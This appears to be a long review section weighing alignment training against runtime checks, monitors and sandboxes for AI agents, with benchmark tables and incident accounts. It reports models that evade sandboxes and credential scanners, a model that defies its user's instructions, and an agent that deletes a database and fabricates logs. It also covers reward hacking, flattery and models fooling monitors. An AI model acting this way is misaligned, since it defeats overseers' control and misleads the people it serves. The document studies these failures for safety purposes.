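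The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that using groups of reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. It also warns that a model trained against a judge with no reference answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. If the judge is also trained on its own verdicts, errors can build up until it marks everything correct. A method called SPELL limits this by checking each update of the judge on questions whose answers a fixed rule can verify, but essays and research papers supply few such questions.

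## The case for runtime checks and how well they have performed

Software can check whether code passes its tests without any information about the model that wrote it. Advocates of runtime checks want AI agents to depend on facts that can be checked this way, so that a fault in a model's training does less damage. They have fairly good evidence that checks stop harmful actions by coding agents, but much weaker evidence that checks keep judgements good.

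### Five mismatches

Ng and colleagues argue that training alone can't make an agent safe, because of five mismatches between what training provides and what agents need in use. They think even a much larger model would have the same problems.

Training relies on a proxy, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy's errors without anyone noticing. A permission system that makes an agent ask before it runs shell commands relies on a written rule instead. Agents can exploit gaps in rules too, but Ng and colleagues expect those violations to be visible, so that developers can fix them within hours. In their example, though, the rule only requires the agent to ask. A person still decides whether the command runs, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of such requests.

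Training data are also limited, while millions of users send requests that nobody foresaw. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from about 13,000 human demonstrations. A list of permitted tools applies equally to familiar and unforeseen requests, but people edit such lists. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for instance, which in practice allows almost any command. According to Anthropic, the share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. So a rule-based check can drift too, because users loosen it to save time.

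The next mismatch concerns what an agent reports about its own work. Ng and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in all 21 runs of one task, even when it had clear instructions not to. They therefore want the harness, the software that connects a model to the world, to record every tool call, file change and command output. Each record $e_i$ gets a hash, a short code computed from that record and the previous hash:

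$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If someone later alters the third record, its hash no longer fits, and neither do the ones after it.

A fluent answer can also be false, so Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence from soft. Evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can check it without relying on the agent's own report, as when the harness reruns the tests. They cite a finding that 7.8 percent of plausible fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests. Such checks suit code better than some of their other examples. In one study, OpenAI's speech transcription model Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of transcriptions. Ng and colleagues suggest that consulting an outside source would expose each fabrication, but a transcript can only be checked against the recording, which requires another transcriber.

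Finally, an agent protected only by its training has no backup if that training weakens. According to Ng and colleagues, fine-tuning on about ten harmless examples can weaken safety training by more than 30 percent. They illustrate the use of additional safeguards with an agent that has to fix a bug. It works in a sandbox without network access and may read files and run tests freely, but it needs a person's approval to delete files or publish code. A monitor checks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a password and then writing a file. The harness accepts the fix only if the log contains the change, a run of the developers' tests, the result and a code linking them.

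Ng and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to defeat every preventive layer and also produce consistent evidence. They are too optimistic about the evidence. A patch that fixes the bug and also adds a way to leak passwords can pass every test, because the tests cover only what their writers thought of. A formal result in the paper has the same limit. It states that if each monitor watches a different kind of event, the combined system enforces all of their rules, but it doesn't establish that the rules are good. Ng and colleagues also concede that unreliable tests would still lead the harness to accept bad work.

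### A control that the agent cannot reach

These layers help only if the agent can't switch them off. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) point out that many current checks run inside the same program as the agent. An agent that can execute code in that program may be able to replace the check, skip it or reach the same result with a tool the check doesn't cover. Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for a control that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

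| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The control runs as a separate process | The agent rewrites the control |
| Every consequential action has to pass through it | The agent takes another route |
| If the control fails, the action does not happen and the agent stops | An outage turns into permission |
| Outsiders can verify a signed record of every approval | A compromised control approves actions unnoticed |

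The last requirement also closes a gap in a simple hash chain. Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute every hash. Dobrin and Chmiel have the operator sign the chain with a key that the control doesn't hold, so a forged chain would fail verification.

This approach has been called execution-time alignment. It restricts what a model may do after the model has selected an action, whereas training influences what the model is likely to produce, and prompts and filters restrict what it may output. The person who runs the agent sets the policy, so the control is independent of the model's maker but only as good as that policy.

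Dobrin and Chmiel built such a control and tested it on a system that improves its own software. An adversary inside the system attempted 1,000 changes. The control refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296. With the kill switch on, it refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones, as its designers intended. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, none bypassed the control.

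These are good results for a rule-based check, though Dobrin and Chmiel designed the attacks themselves and had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it. They assumed the adversary could not read the operator's key. They also used formal methods to prove that the control refuses actions when it should be closed, but the proof doesn't cover the part that evaluates the policy.

Even this control needed testing for version shift. Dobrin and Chmiel had translated it from one programming language to another, and both versions gave the same output on 1,000 test requests before the switch. The first full daily comparison after deployment still found nine differences that a smaller routine test had missed. Such differences are easier to fix than a shift between two language models, because engineers can trace each one to its cause.

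### Whether anyone claims that checks are enough

Neither Ng and colleagues nor Dobrin and Chmiel claim that runtime checks are sufficient without training. Ng and colleagues call their runtime contract the "missing half of alignment", which leaves the other half to training. They also exclude tasks that have no checkable standard, because the contract is meant to control an agent's effects and not its thinking. Dobrin and Chmiel describe their control as a complement to training, and say it is necessary but not sufficient for systems that modify themselves.

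Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, come closest to the strong claim. They start from the observation that an agent can have permission for every single action and still become unsafe as its behaviour changes. Their system allows an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon .$$

$S$ estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on what the system has observed. $U$ estimates the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted, $SB$ the risk that the system treats some groups of people unfairly, and $RG$ the risk that an innocent-looking action is part of a harmful sequence. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a safety margin.

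Suppose $S = 0.7$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and each of the three risks is 0.1. The right side is then 0.4, and a bank agent may transfer 4,800 dollars. If the agent has already sent four such sums to the same account, perhaps to stay below a reporting limit, $RG$ might rise to 0.5. The right side would then be 0.8, and the system would block the fifth transfer. A rule applied to each transfer separately would have allowed it.

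Marín and Chaudhary describe three properties of their framework (continuous monitoring, anticipation of trouble and restrictions that only tighten) as "collectively sufficient for documented failure modes". The claim is considerably limited because it covers only documented failures. They conjecture that their list of three risks is complete, and they name some forms of deception by a model as possible exceptions. They also prove that their controller always has a permitted move, but only because stopping the agent counts as one. They hypothesize that the controller can keep an agent both safe and running, but leave this for later tests.

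So none of these proposals makes the strong claim. They differ from approaches that rely on training mostly on which layer should get more effort and which should have final control over an action.

### What a rule can decide

Suppose a conference gives an AI agent access to its submission system, where the agent reads papers, files reviews and deletes its own old drafts. A rule can allow the agent to delete a file only if the file is in the agent's draft folder and nobody else has edited it. Software can check both conditions and will get the same result every time.

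The agent then files a review that gives a paper 2 out of 4 because its main idea had appeared in earlier work. Rules can confirm that 2 is a valid rating, that the earlier work exists and that the agent opened the whole paper. They can't determine whether the two ideas are the same, or whether the agent would have overlooked the similarity in a paper by a famous author, so an unfair review can satisfy every rule. Ng and colleagues would have a person approve the review before it takes effect, but the judgement would be no easier for that person.

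More elaborate rules can cover sequences of actions. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that starts a timer when an agent requests a bank transfer. If no manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the system reports a violation. MI9 also compares an agent's recent actions with its usual ones for the same goal. For example, it could detect that a trading agent had started taking larger positions without a change in its stated aim. This kind of detector finds changes in behaviour, so an agent that was wrong from the beginning would not trigger it.

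On 1,033 made-up scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81 percent of violations. But language models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and scored the results, so the figure is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform with real agents. MI9 blocked only about 58 percent of the attempts as they happened.

Its false positive rate was close to zero, but Wang and colleagues define this rate as the share of alarms that were false. If a check raises 100 alarms and one is false, their rate is 1 percent whether the agent took ten harmless actions or ten thousand. The usual false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger an alarm, which determines how often a check interrupts legitimate work. It would be 10 percent in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second.

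### The regress of judges

A model-based check can address questions that rules can't, such as whether a user meant to authorise a deletion. But the check is itself a trained model, so someone has to test whether its verdicts are right. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it. It may miss the same problems the agent misses, and its verdicts may change when Anthropic replaces Sonnet 4.6. A second model could monitor the classifier and a third could monitor the second, but each added model would also need checking, a problem Marín and Chaudhary call "governing the governor".

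Marín and Chaudhary try to avoid this regress by using statistical tests instead of language models. However, these tests need thresholds and a record of normal behaviour, and their own list of ways a system can deteriorate includes outdated settings. The regress can also end with a rule, if the question is factual, or with a person, who may be tired or wrong.

A model-based check that stops half of an agent's harmful actions is still worth having, even if nobody can guarantee which half. Ball and colleagues proved that some models defeat every fast outside filter, but that doesn't make checks on ordinary models less useful. Establishing how good the checks' verdicts are requires human labels, known outcomes or facts that software can look up, and adding more judges can't replace these.

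Developers can also make a judge harder to influence by limiting what it reads. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting this material back made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions. But without it, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a search or made up the name.

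### Approval classifiers for coding agents

Miss rates in several public tests of auto mode's classifier range from 5.7 to 81 percent. The tests took place at different times and used different kinds of dangerous action.

| Dangerous actions | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported for this test |
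| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to human testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% of 111 authorised actions |

The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test by other researchers. The researchers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. Claude Opus then judged 253 actions, and people verified its judgements. The test was much harder than ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent.

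In its results, auto mode blocked 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115. The classifier checked 160 actions and missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones, which works out at 64 misses. The other 51, almost half of all the misses, must have passed under fixed rules meant to let safe actions through, such as the one that lets an agent edit files inside the user's project.

The classifier's own misses are mostly errors of judgement about consent. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but taken something the user said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, does not obviously authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. A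 rule can't settle whether the user consented either, since that depends on what the user meant.

People do badly at the same task, at least when they see many requests. In a study that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

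The testers also got worse over a session, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The rate for auto mode, a model-based check, stayed the same. This is the best evidence so far that a check can make oversight more stable over time, although a session lasts hours rather than months.

The gap may be a different size in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands.

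Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model rated the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may reflect who chooses auto mode and for what kind of work.

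The classifier has improved since Anthropic first released it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This favours runtime checks, because a developer can update the information a check uses without retraining the agent.

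A comparison by Trajectory Labs, again paid for by Anthropic, gives some idea of how much training and checks each contribute. It used 72 scenarios in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions meant to take over the agent, and repeated each one ten times. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| | Recent Claude models in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
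| Without the approval check | 0.09% | 19.03% |
| With the approval check | 0% | 5.83% |

Codex's check reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 out of 720. But the Claude models did better without a check than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. The choice of model, presumably including its training against such attacks, mattered more than the check. This is evidence against the idea that a good check makes the state of the training unimportant. Almost no attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without their check, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of how good that check is.

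The exact figures may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the figures. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, which, if anything, should have made the test harder for newer Claude models.

### Judges that monitor legal compliance

Runtime checks suit coding agents because many dangerous commands are recognisable. Judging legal compliance is more like judging an essay or a paper. Dussert (2026) argues in *Who judges the judges?* that a system that met its legal obligations at release may stop meeting them when people use it in new ways. The European Union's AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, and Dussert proposes doing part of this with language models that score a system's answers while people use it.

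Dussert tested four small open models as judges on 49 pairs of prompts and answers. Each pair came with four yes-or-no questions about one of five subjects, such as privacy or transparency. One question was whether the answer stated its limits where they mattered for the user's decision. Every judge answered the questions in three orders. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the prepared labels.

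| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The order of the questions mattered even more on single subjects. Phi-4-mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5 to 52.5 percent when the questions were mixed. Mistral was the most stable judge but also the worst, scoring close to chance. Its written reasons nearly always fitted its verdicts, so a reader would have found a coherent argument for the wrong conclusion. In early versions of the test, some models instead described a violation correctly and then marked the answer as compliant.

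The sample is too small to rank the judges with confidence. Dussert estimates that agreement on a single subject could be off by as much as 30 percentage points, and experts have not yet validated the labels. The results also don't separate missed violations from false alarms, and a company would need to know how common each is before relying on such a judge. Larger models may do much better.

Dussert proposes assigning each subject to the judge that handles it best. The resulting panel agreed with the labels 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for the best single judge. But Dussert chose the judges using the same 49 cases on which the panel was then tested, which favours the panel, so a fair comparison needs new cases. Another proposal is to have several judges score the same answer and send it to a person when they disagree. This seems sensible for borderline answers, though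 it would not reveal errors that all the judges make.

### Selecting for consistency

If small changes in presentation alter a judge's verdict, a developer could try to reduce the inconsistency directly. *Evaluative Coherence Regulation (ECR)* proposes a layer that does this while a model is in use. The layer is meant to reduce contradictions between successive replies, unjustified changes of position under user pressure, and answers that give in too readily to what the user seems to want.

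The layer leaves the model's weights alone. It has the model produce several candidate responses and scores each of them from 0 to 1 on five measures:

- how much the evaluations vary
- how often they contradict each other
- how smoothly the response develops
- how stable its expectations are
- how far it diverges from a policy

It then selects a response that stays consistent. The layer works without correct answers to compare against, so it can be used on essays and research papers, which seldom have them.

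A layer that checks only the pattern of an AI's answers, with no access to the truth, can mistake a justified reversal for an unjustified one. If an AI reviewer praises a proof and somebody then points out a real error in it, the reviewer should change its judgement. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones when a user objected, so a layer that discouraged every reversal would also prevent corrections.

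The evidence for ECR is slight. The abstract mentions formal definitions, a selection procedure and a worked numerical example, but no trial with a real model. It also describes ECR as a way to contain unreliable behaviour rather than as a check on truth. Dussert's results for Mistral show that a trial would need to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

### When the monitored model changes

A monitor can also become less accurate because the model it watches has changed. This matters for a common AI safety plan: train a model with one monitor's verdicts and keep a second monitor out of training. Developers hope the held-out monitor will reveal misbehaviour even if the model learns to fool the first. In preliminary experiments, researchers tested whether held-out monitors stay reliable.

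Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where it earned a reward for passing a visible test. The model could solve the problem properly or cheat by writing the expected answer into the code. In most training runs, it also lost reward if a chosen monitor rated its work as suspicious. The monitors were a weaker and a stronger language model, each used with and without access to Qwen's written reasoning, and two probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In each run with a penalty, one monitor influenced the training, while the others monitored the model without affecting it.

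A monitor can fail in two ways here. Cheating may come to look less suspicious, so that it falls below a threshold set before training. A new threshold can repair this if cheating still looks more suspicious than honest work. The monitor may also lose its ability to tell the two apart, which no threshold can repair. The researchers measured this ability by the distance $d'$ between the average scores for cheating and for honest work, in standard deviations. It is related to the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen cheating answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

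$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d' = 0$, the chance is 50 percent and the monitor is useless.

Some held-out monitors did get worse. Training against a probe weakened all the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker language model weakened the probes. In one run, Qwen learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weaker monitors. The stronger model with access to the reasoning was held out of that training, but it rated everything as suspicious, including honest solutions. Its $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its chance of ranking a cheating answer above an honest one fell from 99.6 to about 81 percent.

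The probes became useless in the same run, although their weights had not changed either. They were applied to a frozen copy of the original Qwen as it read the new answers, so they failed because the text had changed, not because Qwen's internal activity had. In the error formula from the beginning, the mix of items $D_t$ changed while the judge's weights $\theta$ stayed fixed. This shows more directly than the comparisons of successive versions that a frozen judge can become less accurate, though over training steps rather than months of use.

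However, Qwen seldom fooled the stronger language-model monitor, and training against that monitor made most of the others better at telling cheating from honest work. Held-out monitors' fixed thresholds also failed more often than their ability to tell the two apart, so setting new thresholds after training would have made some of them usable again. Part of the decline was unrelated to the penalty, because most monitors got slightly worse even when no monitor influenced the training.

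The experiments covered one small model and one kind of task, with few runs in each condition and wide margins of error. They can't show which monitors will fail in a commercial system, but they give developers a reason to retest every monitor after each round of training, using labelled examples of the new model's behaviour.

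## What deployed systems have shown

Public records of how AI products behave show which faults reached real users and who noticed them. Companies change many things at once in these products, so causes are harder to isolate than in an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Most of the records also describe something that went wrong. Many of the most detailed ones are OpenAI's accounts of its own systems.

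### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The update made it praise users' ideas too readily and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. That week, ChatGPT would have been more likely to say yes to the woman who asked about her bakery, whether or not her plan was good.

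OpenAI published two accounts of sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. The GPT‑4o update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

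Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not describe any experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time.

The model went through four kinds of test before release.

| Test | What it measured | Outcome |
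|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a few users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model behaved as intended in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

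None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written standard for its models explicitly discouraged it. The company released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later said that decision was wrong.

The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault, because it counted the same kind of clicks that the new reward had trained the model to earn. Users who enjoy flattery click thumbs-up in both training and trial, so the trial favoured flattery just as the training had. The staff who had doubts were judging the conversations directly, and OpenAI now thinks they had noticed something its measurements missed.

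OpenAI watched the new version for two days, and by Sunday user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT reads before every conversation. The company says this edit quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In terms of the error formula, the weights changed but the intended standard stayed the same. This makes the episode a version shift, like the ones in AI peer review, and weak evidence that alignment fixed at training is insufficient. The old version would have kept behaving as before if OpenAI had left it alone, and OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to it. But the episode does show that writing down a standard doesn't ensure that training will follow it, because a new reward can outweigh it.

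The episode also provides little evidence in favour of runtime checks. OpenAI mentions people reviewing feedback and usage, but no automatic alarm on the running system. Editing the system prompt did help before OpenAI restored the earlier weights. But OpenAI gives no figures for sycophancy before, during or after the update, so it is unknown how much the edit helped or how much the restored version flattered people.

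Afterwards OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave two reasons. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Tests before release caught a decline that further training had failed to prevent. Such tests are neither training nor a runtime check, and in both episodes much depended on whether the company had a test for the right fault.

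### A model that kept looking for a way round

The next case concerns a model's judgements about its own actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. When a limited group at OpenAI used the model under monitoring, it did things that the company had not anticipated in any of its tests.

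In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published its results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

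In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose openly to the user and in its reasoning.

Training failed in both cases, since the model put finishing the task ahead of following its instructions. The rule-based checks failed too. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped at such barriers and returned to the user. That is partly why the sandbox had looked more secure than it was. This is a problem for the claim that runtime checks are sufficient, because the same check can protect less when the model is more persistent.

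OpenAI paused the model's use and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

The new monitor is meant to address the problem Marín and Chaudhary raised, that permitted steps can add up to harm. The training change is equally relevant to drift. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. Their weights stay the same during a session, so this is an example from actual use of a model becoming less faithful to its instructions as its context grows, much as the models in the experiments by Geng and colleagues changed their stated positions. OpenAI reports that training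 the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer sessions, which supports the view that better training can last. It gives no figures for either finding.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out. Some readers would rate that as more severe, and nobody outside OpenAI rated the missed actions. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, partly by chance and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly.

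The company then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks when it published the account. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing and for reporting candidly, but objects that a developer who fixes each incident as it appears may leave the underlying fault in place. On this view, a model that ignores its user's limits whenever it can will find the next gap as it becomes more capable. Several weeks without serious circumvention can't settle whether the fault remains, because the model may have improved or may simply not have found another gap it can use.

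### When a model's reasoning becomes less informative

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. The long-horizon model was easy to catch this way because it wrote that it meant to get around the scanner. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it is stronger evidence of Astra's ability to evade them than of its tendency to do so.

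In the same document, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour.

These two findings make each other harder to interpret. Suppose Sol commits 100 serious violations and a monitor flags 80 of them. Astra would get 40 flags if it committed 50 violations and the monitor still caught 80 percent, but also if it committed 80 and the monitor caught only half. The first explanation may well be right, since Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But flag counts measure a change in behaviour only if the monitor misses the same share of violations for both models, and OpenAI had just reported a reason to doubt that.

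A check that reads a model's reasoning can therefore become outdated even if it stays the same, as the held-out monitors did in the experiments with Qwen. Astra is less direct evidence of this, since OpenAI does not attribute the decline to training against a monitor. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including in work for outside customers, and by calling for ways to inspect alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

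### What the audits of incidents can establish

A single company's accounts can't show how common a kind of failure is. Ng and colleagues collected cases from many companies. Their largest set contains 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, taken from research papers, security reports, news stories and databases of vulnerabilities and AI incidents. They judged that a layered set of runtime checks could have fully prevented 40 of these failures and limited another 11. They attributed only one incident, involving Meta's AI system CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals.

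This way of coding favours Ng and colleagues' thesis. They judged what a "functional" check would have done when they already knew the failure, and in hindsight one can describe a working check for almost anything. They also considered only one remedy. In one of their cases, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. A permission rule would have prevented the deletion, and so would training that taught the model to respect the freeze. If Ng and colleagues had also asked how many of the 52 incidents better training could have prevented, that number might have been high too, because an incident can be preventable by either remedy.

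Public incidents are also an uneven sample. A deleted database or a leaked password attracts attention and leaves evidence, while thousands of slightly unfair essay marks probably do neither. The survey did not count the harmless actions that the same checks would have blocked. Ng and colleagues partly acknowledge these limits, since they offer the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not proof of what caused each incident.

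A second audit covers 32 cases in which a system claimed to have finished a task, or to be correct, when it had not or was not. Apart from one disputed case, each had to be a real, dated incident with two independent sources, and known facts had to contradict the system's claim. One example is the Air Canada assistant that invented a refund policy, for which the airline was held responsible. Ng and colleagues then named the least evidence that would have exposed each false claim:

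| Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A check that the cited source exists and supports the claim | 8 |
| A log of what happened | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| A look at the state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The audit includes only cases that a known fact contradicts, which makes them reliable but also means that checking facts could have exposed every one. It would not include an AI reviewer that gives a weak paper 3 out of 4, because no known fact contradicts the score. Five of the 32 cases needed a person's approval, which is only as reliable as the person's attention. The audit therefore supports runtime checks for claims that somebody can look up, but it does not show how well those checks would work on matters of judgement.

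It can be hard to tell whether an agent's judgement or the controls around it failed. Reports said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro try to delete and rebuild part of a service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon instead blamed misconfigured access controls, which would mean a rule-based check failed.

For their audit of products, Ng and colleagues scored the public documentation of 11 tools and one benchmark. Eleven of the 12 record the output of an agent's tool calls, and nine record changes to files. Only the benchmark and GitHub Copilot's coding agent require such evidence before they accept work as finished, and the reliability of Copilot's check depends largely on the tests that a project's developers have written. This audit depends less on hindsight, and it makes a good case that companies collect evidence but seldom require it. It does not compare how often products with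 and without this requirement fail, so it can't show that the requirement reduces failures.

### How OpenAI now combines the layers

In July 2026, agents running on another internal OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report from October, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those tests.

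OpenAI responded by strengthening every layer of its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes tighter isolation for untrusted code and classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

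At the end of September, the company proposed that developers write a safety case before each large round of reinforcement learning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries where failures kill people. OpenAI's version rests on three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

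- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. Automatic graders should not see its reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide what it is doing.
- **Containment.** Developers should let models from the training run attack the sandbox, and then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions and pause the run before they do harm. Developers should keep the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

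IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as to generate data or grade other models. Tracing is especially important for AI judges, since a faulty judge can pass its errors to every model trained on its verdicts.

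The proposal covers only training, not systems in use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about their own sketch a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. When a model gains wider access in use, alignment and system-level controls become more important. On this view, both layers are needed, but the company relies most on a model's training when the model can reach the most people.

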